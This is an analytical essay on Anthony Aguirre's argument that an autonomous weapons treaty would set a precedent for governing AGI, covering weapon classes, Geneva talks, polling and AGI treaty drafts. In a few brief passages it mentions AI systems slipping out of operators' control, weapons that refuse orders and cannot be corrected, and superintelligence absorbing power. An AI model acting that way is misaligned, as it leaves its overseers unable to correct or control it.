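# Anthony Aguirre's argument that an autonomous weapons treaty would set a precedent for governing AGI

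## What Aguirre proposed and which weapons he meant

An autonomous weapon system is a physically armed system that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, mostly as a question about the laws of war. On 11 November 2020, the physicist Anthony Aguirre published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay arguing that people whose main worry is a global catastrophe have reasons of their own to support an autonomous weapons treaty. One was that the treaty would serve as a trial run and a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

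Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), he said he had spent his career studying the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. About ten years before the interview, he said, he, his colleague Max Tegmark and a few others began to think about the long-term future and the technologies that might transform it. Those conversations led to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014. FLI tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for most of its existence. Its *Anthony Aguirre* page lists him as the institute's president and chief executive, and as a creator of the forecasting site Metaculus. He wrote the essay on FLI's behalf.

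Aguirre addressed the essay to effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out where money or effort does the most good. Part of the movement concentrates on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He posted the essay on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, and on LessWrong, a related site where people often discuss AI risk. He had a strong impression that many of these readers doubted that autonomous weapons mattered, although he had never seen the argument for that view in writing. A commenter pointed him to two sceptical posts on the EA Forum, both by one person, and Aguirre acknowledged that he had read them only after finishing his own.

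Aguirre thought people doubted the cause because they believed that autonomous weapons do more good than harm, that nobody can stop them, or that they are somebody else's problem. The last objection carries particular weight among effective altruists, who commonly rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Aguirre claimed that this cause did well on all three counts, since few organisations worked on it intensively, the public knew little about it, and few companies yet had much money at stake.

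He gives three reasons to limit autonomous weapons. Doing so would give rival states practice in the coordination that AGI will require. Some cheap autonomous weapons would be a new weapon of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. And autonomous weapons in general would make wars more likely to start and to escalate, even to nuclear war, so the expected harm would far outweigh the soldiers' lives they might save.

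### Sorting the weapons by target

Aguirre was concerned with weapons that combine some form of AI with physical armament. He left out military AI that helps people plan or identify targets while a person still makes the decision, and he set aside cyberweapons, including those that use AI, as an important but separate issue. He sorted the remaining weapons by what their designers mean them to attack.

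Anti-personnel weapons attack people. Aguirre divided them into lethal weapons, in which he included those that cause gross injury, and non-lethal weapons, which he did not pursue. He explained in footnotes that a robot that cannot kill has no need to defend itself, so it can take a lot of damage while it subdues someone without hurting them. But a robot that does this too well would give an authoritarian government a cheap way to suppress its own population, and turning it into a lethal weapon might take little more than running the same software on different hardware.

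Force-on-force weapons attack the enemy's military vehicles, installations or weapons. Aguirre found those that attack crewed targets "relatively less intrinsically concerning" because the targets are more likely to be legitimate and any huge-scale damage would be to an army. He added that this category might not last, since a military that keeps losing crewed vehicles will probably replace them with uncrewed ones.

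Aguirre's view of force-on-force weapons that attack other autonomous weapons depended heavily on the case. He knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit automated defences on ships. But a very effective shield against ballistic missiles could upset nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side knowing that it cannot escape retaliation.

The US Navy's Phalanx system, an uncontroversial ship defence, identifies and fires at incoming missiles or threatening aircraft. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Communications of the ACM consulted, gave it as an example of limited autonomy already in service. It belongs with the weapons Aguirre wanted to leave alone when it fires at missiles, but it is a force-on-force weapon with a crewed target when it fires at a piloted aircraft.

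A drone that flies to a given area, recognises a tank and dives on it will probably kill the crew, but it targets the vehicle, which makes it a force-on-force weapon. Aguirre's scheme neither bans nor exempts it. The word "slaughterbot" comes from a 2017 FLI campaign film and means a cheap, small autonomous drone that kills individual people. Aguirre described it as a microdrone plus a bullet plus smartphone components. It is lethal and anti-personnel, and he put it at the top of his list for prohibition.

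One commenter questioned why weapons aimed at vehicles would have legitimate targets so much more often than weapons aimed at people, since a system that can hit military vehicles and installations can presumably hit civilian ones too. Aguirre replied that such a system would not be specialised for civilian targets. Someone can fire an anti-tank weapon at people, but it is not designed for that, and he expected that most anti-tank weapons that are used are fired at tanks.

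The reply seems right about anti-tank weapons, but the commenter had asked about civilian vehicles and buildings, and a bus is no harder to hit than a tank. The reply is weaker still for small drones, whose targets are largely set by software. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes autonomous weapons as matching sensor data against a pre-programmed "target profile". Changing that profile may put the same drone in a different class. Aguirre came close to conceding this in a footnote, where he warned that users might quickly repurpose small, scalable weapons for other kinds of target. A ban on a class of weapon would therefore have to cover software and use as well as the aircraft.

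His reasons also apply unevenly to his classes of weapons. Only slaughterbots and similar weapons could plausibly count as weapons of mass destruction. The risk of accidental escalation, which he called probably the most worrisome, comes from all types of autonomous weapons, especially those that fight one another too fast for people to intervene. Some of the weapons he was readiest to permit are built for such fights. A ban on slaughterbots alone would leave most of the escalation risk in place, and the rules for permitted weapons would have to address it.

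### What the agreement would contain

Aguirre wanted an international agreement and thought lesser measures would probably have little effect. He dismissed as a straw man the idea of a country giving up these weapons while its rivals kept them, because multilateral arms control is meant to bind all parties. The provisions he listed were examples, chosen because he believed many states, including major military powers, might accept them.

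The agreement would prohibit some well-defined classes outright, as existing law does for biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. It would start with slaughterbots because they are prone to abuse and offer major powers relatively little military advantage. It would include no general ban on defensive systems. Aguirre thought automated weapons that mainly defend against missiles and other uncrewed objects should very probably stay legal, as should autonomous systems that injure nobody. He left the cases in between, including the anti-tank drone, to the negotiators.

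For weapons that stayed legal, he suggested rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control, backed by national regulations. He did not draft the rules, but roughly they would cover who may transfer the weapons to whom, how states keep track of them, how investigators establish who launched an attack, and what a person must decide or supervise before a weapon uses force. For examples, he pointed readers to a "roadmapping exercise", a sketch of consensus recommendations from a meeting of technical experts with very different views on autonomous weapons. *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), an article on an expert roadmap of this kind, opens by acknowledging that lethal autonomous weapons raise legal, moral and strategic problems, and that AI could also help armies obey the laws of war and spare non-combatants. The experts' agreement is some evidence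 that the middle ground is negotiable, though they did not have to answer to armed forces.

Aguirre also hoped that publicity about the dangers would push militaries to invest in defences, preferably ones that use no AI or have no offensive use. He envisioned states generally prohibiting anti-personnel weapons but still preparing defences against them. States would either ban the other autonomous weapons or hold them in a stable détente.

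The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has proposed bans of different scope. An earlier FLI open letter called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Five months before Aguirre's essay, Jones (2020), in *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, called a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons the ideal outcome, which sounds much broader than Aguirre's list. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Jones did not count missile defence as an autonomous weapon, because its target is not human, while Aguirre counted it and then exempted it. They differed more on what to do if no treaty came. Jones saw value in political declarations, weapons reviews and national rules as steps towards a treaty, while Aguirre expected little from anything short of an agreement.

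The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page currently calls for states to ban autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable, or function beyond meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. Human control here means that a person makes or supervises the decision to use force, with enough understanding to be responsible for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position in its advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026), which asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and to limit the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use of those they permit.

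FLI's position is stricter than the essay's list of provisions. Aguirre mentioned that FLI and other groups were already seeking a ban on lethal anti-personnel weapons, but the only weapon he named for a ban was the slaughterbot. FLI now applies that word to any weapon that uses AI to find and kill people without human intervention, whatever its size or price. Its tests of predictability and control also apply regardless of the target. FLI would ban an anti-tank drone that its operators could neither predict nor supervise, while Aguirre would have left that decision to the negotiators. A ship's missile defence would pass if the crew could really control it.

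The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not always stated its position this precisely. After the AI company Anthropic refused a US government ultimatum, Max Tegmark praised companies, in FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), for defending the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control. Taken literally, that principle would allow a well-supervised weapon that targets people, which FLI's own policy would not allow.

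### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

The main venue for a treaty has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties have used it to regulate landmines, booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. They took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts on the subject in 2016. The group's 2023 mandate, quoted in Events in Focus (2026), was to formulate the elements of a possible instrument "by consensus" and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

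Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party objects, so one government can block a text that all the others want. Human Rights Watch (2022) listed this rule among four defects of the forum, along with the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. FLI's diplomatic guide names Russia and the United States as examples of states that have blocked agreement because of their own interests. It adds that 66 UN members were not parties to the convention in 2024, and that the talks cover only the law of war, which leaves out most questions about armed groups and human rights. The main product of the first decade of talks was a set of eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019.

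Even if states had adopted a text, it might not have covered anti-personnel weapons, Aguirre's first target. In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the experts' draft contained useful elements on human control but did not address these weapons. In September, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged states to open treaty negotiations at the November conference, according to the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the forum. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree at the conference on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

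The CCW's consensus rule could also serve Aguirre's aim. Any text adopted under it would have passed without objection from the major military powers among the CCW's parties, and he wanted the trial run to give those powers practice in cooperating. Each state could still decline to join.

### How readers received it

The essay won second place and $300 in the EA Forum's prize for November 2020, behind a report on pain. Aaron Gertler, one of the five judges, counted himself among the sceptics Aguirre had in mind. Gertler (2021) wrote in *EA Forum Prize* that the post left him thinking very differently about autonomous weapons, although it did not fully persuade him. He liked that it drew on the history of weapons, which made it less speculative than many posts about future technology, and that Aguirre readily answered comments. Both passages he quoted came from the argument about precedent.

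Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, included the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, in the issue *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021). His co-writer Nicholas, who summarised it, accepted the arguments about a trial run and about mass destruction. He was unsure whether autonomous weapons would make war more or less likely on balance, and his greatest doubt was whether anyone could get all the relevant states to sign. Shah did not think work on autonomous weapons was obviously good, and he recommended a post that argued against a ban. He was still "pretty uncertain overall", but he particularly liked that Aguirre had actually made the case, and he thought the essay had "meaningfully moved the debate forward".

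## Whether a weapons treaty would help to govern AGI

Aguirre made his argument about precedent in running prose, moving between arms races, institutions and technical safety. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Keeping AGI safe will take cooperation between rival states, and their militaries will have to take part.
2. The methods, institutions and ideas for such cooperation will not appear quickly or from nowhere.
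3. Civilian bodies that deal with AI cannot supply them alone, because they leave out military questions.
4. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems as AGI, so states that learned to govern the weapons would learn things they could use on AGI.
5. An agreement on autonomous weapons is within reach, and is easier than other agreements between military powers.
6. Such an agreement would therefore improve the chances of governing AGI well.

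Whether countries can agree on a treaty depends on diplomacy in Geneva and elsewhere. Much of the dispute among Aguirre's readers was about whether the lessons of a weapons treaty would apply to governing AGI at all.

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both tempt rivals into a dangerous race. Militaries and national governments will inevitably be involved with autonomous weapons, while with AGI military involvement is possible and government involvement is likely. Both fields are likely to involve secrecy and information too dangerous to publish. Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more openly with weapons. Both may behave unpredictably and slip out of their operators' control. Finally, early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent,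 and later versions because they are competent.

The technical parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI seem stronger than the political ones. A weapon that always obeys, even when a commander gives it an illegal order, removes a barrier that human soldiers sometimes provide. If it can refuse orders, it may also refuse lawful ones, and its operators may be unable to correct it. Developers of AGI face much the same choice between a system that obeys anyone in charge and one that acts on its own judgement. Aguirre acknowledges a political difference, writing that governments and armed forces have to be involved with weapons but only that they may be involved with AGI.

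Aguirre expected some help from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that sets economic policy standards, and from standards bodies and EU regulation. But he thought such institutions deliberately excluded military matters to make agreement easier, while the worst kind of AGI race would be about military power. The EU's AI Act of 2024 fits his description, since it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The gap has narrowed a little, as governments now discuss military AI at the REAIM summits. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from a Canadian think tank, reports that an expert commission informing that work recommended a permanent multilateral dialogue in September 2025, but it compares advocating such measures now to "screaming into the void".

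A successful treaty could help to govern AGI in four ways. States might agree on which decisions people may hand to machines. Diplomats, scientists and officers might gain experience and institutions to work in. Rivals might learn that they can avoid a race. Militaries might become more careful with AI in general. Aguirre did not separate these effects, but each needs different evidence.

### A shared line on delegation

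Aguirre considers it a deep moral error to let a machine decide to take a human life. He hoped a treaty would draw at least some worldwide line between acceptable and unacceptable delegation to AI.

A critic on the EA Forum thought that the world needs to learn how to develop AGI safely and responsibly, and that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would remove a chance to practise. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. Societies could also use other settings, such as judicial review, to work out which life-and-death decisions to delegate to machines. He wanted rival powers to practise agreeing on what to prohibit and then enforcing the agreement.

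The critic assumed that nobody was trying to prepare a ban on AGI, but Aguirre now wants something close to one. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that governments should "close the gates" to AGI and to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Aguirre, 2025). He separates what states must prohibit, which requires crisp definitions and practical verification, from powerful general systems that they should manage, which will involve many grey areas. He divided his list for weapons in the same way. Practice at prohibition is useful to anyone who shares his present view.

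A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict different things from a treaty on advanced AI, though. It would govern what armed forces let a weapon do. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, would apply much earlier, when AI systems are trained. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to prohibit training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Governments could agree that machines must not choose whom to kill without having any view on how large a training run may be.

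Rival states have also agreed, without a weapons treaty, that some decisions should not be delegated to machines. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a retrospective by the charitable funder Founders Pledge, reports that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch, and that the same position entered US law a few weeks later. The statement shows that the United States and China can agree on such a principle, but it included no means of verification and required neither side to give up a capability it was known to want.

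### Trained people and institutions

Eight months before Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute's podcast featured a discussion of the precedent argument with Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. The show notes to the episode, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), predict that the lines people draw on these weapons "will set precedents" for later AI governance. But Scharre did not think that autonomous weapons were an existential risk, and he thought the specific rules might not matter much. For people worried about more advanced AI, he saw value in getting states, scientists, militaries and campaigners to reach some agreement, because it would build "institutional muscle memory". He pointed out that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had grown out of the people and relationships behind the bans on landmines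 and cluster munitions.

That is good evidence about campaigners but weaker evidence about officers and officials, whose cooperation Aguirre most wanted. The nuclear launch statement comes closer to his case. Founders Pledge credits it to years of patient work, including unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese. The organisation paid for some of those meetings, so it has a reason to think well of them. If its account is right, though, people can gain the experience without a treaty. Even the stalled Geneva talks will have trained some of the diplomats who might negotiate about AGI, so this benefit depends least on success.

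Inspectors' experience with autonomous weapons would be less useful for AGI. Slaughterbots need only cheap consumer parts, while the most capable AI needs specialised chips that very few companies can make. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make the logic dies, the core component of those chips. Inspectors could in principle track everything that leaves those factories, but there is no comparable way to track small drones. AGI development may therefore be easier to monitor than the weapons in this respect, but inspectors who had spent a decade tracing drones would have to learn a different job.

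### If companies build AGI

A LessWrong commenter doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool, and saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of attempts to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible. He wrote that if AGI emerged firmly in the private sector, with governments in a secondary role, work on autonomous weapons would be less relevant as a precedent and work at bodies like the OECD would matter much more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities because nobody knew which would happen.

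The commenter has so far been right about who builds the technology. In 2026 private companies build the leading models. Aguirre notes that several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were founded explicitly to develop AGI. Scher counts private development among the main differences from nuclear weapons, which governments own and operate.

But governments have had a major role too. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, and its government has received recommendations to start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centred on the company's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop. Diplomats had been discussing the same issue in Geneva, and now it affected the terms on which a leading AI developer would work with the military. Someone who had spent years on rules for autonomous weapons would have had useful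 expertise.

An AGI treaty would still require states to restrain AI developers, and a weapons ban would give them little practice at that. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would oblige each government to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from training AI above the limit. States would have to restrain some of their most valuable companies, at a cost to the whole economy, whereas a ban on slaughterbots would mostly restrain their own armed forces and a few suppliers.

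### Proof that rivals can avoid a race

Aguirre wrote in 2020 that arms races are easy to lose and hard to win. A country loses if it fails to compete or if the competition leaves everyone in more danger. He argued that avoiding a race in autonomous weapons would set a precedent "by recognizing that even each participant's interests are better served" by some cooperation.

A commenter found this confusing. Arms races often resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players may fail to cooperate even when they all know that cooperation would be better for them. For example, two countries might each have to decide whether to build a weapon. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with country A's ranking first.

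| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B refrains (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, even though both can see that they would get 3 each if neither built.

Posting as aaguirre, Aguirre apologised for writing unclearly. He had not meant that a country should switch to cooperation on its own, and he agreed that the key problem was to create a mechanism that makes cooperation arise and last. Inspection is one such mechanism. If inspectors detect cheating early enough for the other side to catch up, cheating leads to the bottom-right corner, where both have built and each gets 2, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. So a weapons treaty would offer proof about races only if it came with working inspections or something else that changed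 the payoffs.

By 2025 Aguirre was also stressing another way out of the race. In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that rivals can stop if they come to see the race as suicidal. He thought this had happened late in the Cold War, when the prospect of nuclear winter convinced the superpowers that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. When he used the same example in 2020, a commenter objected that experts disagree about nuclear winter. Aguirre accepted this, but thought that even a 50% chance of ruining one's own civilisation should be enough to deter an attack. On this view, the 4 in the table for building alone becomes a 1, because the winner loses control of its own AI, and neither country has a reason to cheat. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) likewise starts from the idea that no country has an interest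 in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

This solution works only if governments believe that superintelligence would destroy even the country that built it. A government that expects to control its superintelligence still expects a payoff of 4, which is presumably why Aguirre also asks for strong verification. A weapons treaty could not show that the solution works, because a country that was the only one with slaughterbots would not be destroyed by them.

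The small military value of slaughterbots makes a treaty easier to reach, but also makes it weaker evidence that governments could agree to govern AGI. Aguirre himself told the critic who suggested starting with civilian technology that easy agreements might have little value, and that the point was to succeed on something consequential for militaries. Governments have never seen small drones as decisive, but they may come to see AGI that way. In 2025 Aguirre noted that no army has fielded cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which he attributed to choice, but he added that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

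### More cautious militaries

Aguirre thought that one of the most dangerous beliefs in AI was that a system will do what people want by default, as most engineered products do. He hoped that people who had to confront the unpredictability of autonomous weapons would bring some caution to powerful AI, inside and outside the military.

Some of that caution existed already. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that armed forces have a strong incentive to keep humans involved, because they want weapons that work as intended and that an enemy cannot hack. Recent US policy suggests less caution. CIGI reports that the US vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, and that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth issued an AI acceleration strategy in January 2026. No treaty existed to influence these decisions, so they do not refute Aguirre. But they suggest that governments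 need some caution before they will sign a treaty, because a government that means to dominate a technology is unlikely to sign one meant to make it careful.

### Whether one agreement eases the next

The LessWrong commenter who raised the point about companies also expected a weapons treaty to achieve little, and worried that it would use up the goodwill available for global rules on AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill was finite. His intuition was that each agreement creates precedents and mechanisms for others in a virtuous cycle, although he allowed that treaty-making might be more like a legislature, where a party has only so much political capital. If he had to choose, he would take a sensible AGI treaty over a weapons treaty.

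The commenter then explained that they meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If governments imposed a pointless and costly rule on military AI, companies would expect more rules like it and resist them. This danger looks small for AI companies, since few of them sell the weapons that Aguirre wanted to ban, and Anthropic has defended a similar restriction even though doing so hurt the company. Resentment in armed forces seems a more serious possibility.

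History gives the virtuous cycle some support. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear arms control came through separate agreements. States agreed the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. But a sequence is weak evidence that one treaty caused the next. In his account of the late Cold War, Aguirre himself credits a change in what leaders believed about nuclear war, which could have produced several treaties without any of them helping the others. These agreements also all concerned nuclear weapons, whereas Aguirre's argument goes from autonomous weapons to AGI.

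The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even some evidence that a precedent is not necessary. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the treaty's members accepted inspections that gave an international body a degree of control unmatched in earlier voluntary agreements. Finke attributes this to their fear of nuclear war.

The EA Forum critic asked whether anyone had learned much from the 1997 ban on landmines that would help with AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a better comparison. He had a point, because the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, while all three belong to the convention. He said the world had learned something from the convention about governing dangerous technology, but did not say what. One discouraging lesson is that the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran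 a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most regulation does net harm, and that FLI had campaigned with dramatic videos and strong rhetoric before showing that any particular rule would work. He argued that people who want to shape AI policy later must show good judgement now about which problems suit regulation, because others will trust them only if they do not push for bad rules. They would lose that trust by pushing for a poor weapons treaty, so he found the idea of a test case "somewhat less compelling".

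Aguirre answered that militaries will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, so the alternative to a treaty is some other policy. He also thought that arms control was a fairer comparison than domestic regulation. In his view, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had made the world more stable and left the biotechnology and space industries healthy. Habryka replied that the space treaty was a poor example of success because its ambiguity about property hampers asteroid mining. Another participant blamed later governments for failing to update the treaty. Habryka thought that anyone who writes a law should expect that failure, since laws are much harder to repeal than to pass.

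His objection applies especially to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on both issues under one name. Aguirre had heard a related worry, that opposing these weapons would antagonise the US military and reduce advocates' influence elsewhere. He called it "terribly misguided", arguing that an agreement would serve US security and that neither the government nor the military has a single opinion. The campaign has probably gained FLI standing with some governments. FLI co-sponsored its 2026 forum in New York with six of them, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. This doesn't show how the Pentagon or the AI companies regard FLI.

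More than a decade of weapons talks without a binding text could also set a bad precedent for governing AGI. Finke expects states to distrust treaty conditions that have worked badly before.

### The precedents that AGI proposals cite

People who draft AGI treaties look to arms control. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, take their approach to verification partly from US–Soviet missile agreements, and copy inspections on demand from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads. This is good evidence for Aguirre, because a narrow ban that states agreed under the CCW was cited thirty years later in a draft treaty on superintelligence. But they add that the protocol's wording does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by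 accident, while their own treaty would have to prevent both for superintelligence. A protocol on autonomous weapons might be useful in the same limited way.

Scher uses precedent only to show that limits on AI are not an absurd idea, citing the nuclear, biological and chemical agreements and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He warns his audience not to conclude that limiting AI would be routine. Finke surveys eight treaties or groups of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and considers how to decide when to relax the limits in an AI agreement. He proposes four criteria for that decision and ranks precedent last, behind accuracy, national sovereignty and verifiability. He also assumes that the more states fear AI, the less precedent will matter to them.

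Aguirre has largely moved on to limiting AGI directly. In a later forum comment about FLI's call for a pause in giant AI experiments, he argued that outside bodies should hold developers back until the developers show that going further is safe. The summary of *Keep the Future Human* lists technologies that humanity has already limited, including nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons and eugenics, but it does not list autonomous weapons. His plan for superintelligence relies on hard caps on computation and an agreement that starts with the United States and China. *Control Inversion*, which FLI presented in 2026 as his latest study, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

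Scharre still connected the two subjects in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, calling human control over warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI.

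## Whether such a treaty can be agreed and enforced

Aguirre's precedent argument depends on states agreeing to a treaty, which he thought was within reach. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he called the governance of autonomous weapons "the easiest possible opportunity for a 'win' in coordination amongst military powers". He knew that the talks in Geneva were making little progress, but he claimed that agreement on anything else that matters to armed forces would be even harder.

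He based this on who opposed the weapons and who stood to gain from them. Most AI researchers, he wrote, were strongly against an arms race in autonomous weapons. When leading researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for AI, the principle on avoiding such a race won the most support. FLI had organised the conference that produced the principles, so the voters may have been more likely to share its views. A reader pointed to a survey by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, which suggested that AI researchers were fairly willing to work for the US Defense Department. Aguirre answered that few people had responded to the survey and that it had not asked about autonomous weapons. Its battlefield examples involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, which a researcher could be happy to work on while refusing to build autonomous weapons.

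In a footnote, Aguirre reversed the results of a public opinion survey, writing that it showed "about 61% pro and 22% con" on the use of these weapons. A commenter corrected him, but copies of the essay still have the error. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reported that 61% of adults opposed the weapons and 22% supported them. Nine days after Aguirre's essay appeared, Ipsos began another survey, in 28 countries. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported that opposition was still at 61%.

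The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned these surveys and a European poll in which 73% supported a treaty. Aguirre disclosed who paid for the polls he used, and warned that most people knew little about the subject and might easily change their minds.

A bigger problem is that governments had already ignored public opinion. In the 2018 survey, 59% of Russians, 52% of Americans and 74% of South Koreans opposed the weapons, as Amnesty International USA reported. A month earlier, at a CCW meeting, all three countries' governments and Israel's had indicated they would not support treaty negotiations. Aguirre did not explain why public opinion would count for more later.

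American opinion also depends on what other countries do. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% would support it if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that US defence officials describe competition with China in the same way. The poll results are compatible with a treaty, which is meant to keep other countries from going first, but they also suggest that opposition could fade quickly once a rival fields the weapons.

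Aguirre argued that few arms makers earned anything from the weapons a treaty might ban, and that arms makers could make money from defences against those weapons. A commenter replied that a ban would also shrink the market for defences, which gave arms makers a reason to oppose it. Aguirre said this was probably true, but thought it more important that most of them would lose only possible future income. This will no longer be the case once companies start selling the weapons in quantity.

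### When the weapons become useful

The EA Forum critic who asked about landmines did not believe a treaty would be an easy win. The critic mentions his own earlier posts, and Aguirre thanked him for them, so he was almost certainly Kyle Bogosian, who had posted a sceptical essay on these weapons there. Bogosian expected defence companies to support the weapons and national security to become a formidable force in domestic politics. He granted that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers at the time, but thought this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

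Aguirre's reply defended his choice of a military subject over a civilian one but did not address the prediction. To show that the threat was real, he pointed to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, and told his critic that he would probably find lethal autonomous weapons relatively "easy" and "useful" to develop. If anything, this strengthens the prediction, because armies will be less willing to give up the weapons the more useful they are.

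Aguirre could answer that slaughterbots are a special case. He thought they offered major powers little advantage, because small drones with human pilots could do most of the same work unless an enemy blocked their signal, which he considered rare. But jamming has become routine in the war in Ukraine, which gives armies a reason to want drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot.

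In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons were already "too useful to get ban buy-in". They argued that the weapons states ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and recommended limits on use, development and autonomy instead. This criticism might apply to Aguirre's first target, the slaughterbot, but much of his proposal would withstand it, since he wanted rules for most classes of weapon and a ban for only a few.

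### Cheating, civilian software and the person who presses "confirm"

Nicholas, who reviewed the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter* in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, worried that a treaty would weaken the states that joined without slowing the ones that did not. He pointed out that nuclear weapons have been hard to contain, even though a nuclear programme is much more complex and visible than work on drones. An EA Forum reader worried that states would not trust one another to comply, because they could so easily develop autonomous weapons in secret.

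A multilateral treaty would bind all its parties, as Aguirre points out, but it would not stop a state from staying out or cheating. His better answer is that piloted drones can do most of what slaughterbots do, in which case a state that complies loses little. Jamming weakens this answer, though, since it can cut a piloted drone off from its operator. Inspection would also be difficult, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, which the owner could install after the inspectors had left.

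A LessWrong commenter thought that a treaty could only delay the inevitable, though they considered even a delay very worthwhile. They argued that a lasting ban needs a high technical barrier between what is legal and what is not. In 2020 that barrier was navigation software, but university researchers, agricultural drone companies and Amazon were working on the same problem as the arms makers, and no government was going to stop them. Quadcopters were already on sale, and attaching a handgun or a small bomb to one took little more than string. The commenter expected that organised criminals, at least, would eventually be able to buy such weapons.

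Aguirre agreed that determined people would be hard to stop from building autonomous weapons, probably harder than with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because drones have many civilian uses and are safe to build. But he saw a huge difference between amateurs, or even armies working in secret, and an open race between major powers. He thought that no amateur would build a drone weapon of mass destruction, and that defences might keep up with a less determined programme.

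This seems right. A treaty could stop large orders, public testing and exports even if it could not stop a workshop from making the weapons. But it would then achieve less against terrorists and gangs, whom FLI still treats as part of the problem. FLI's military AI specialist Anna Hehir said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make some autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to hurry, but it is also close to what the commenter had predicted.

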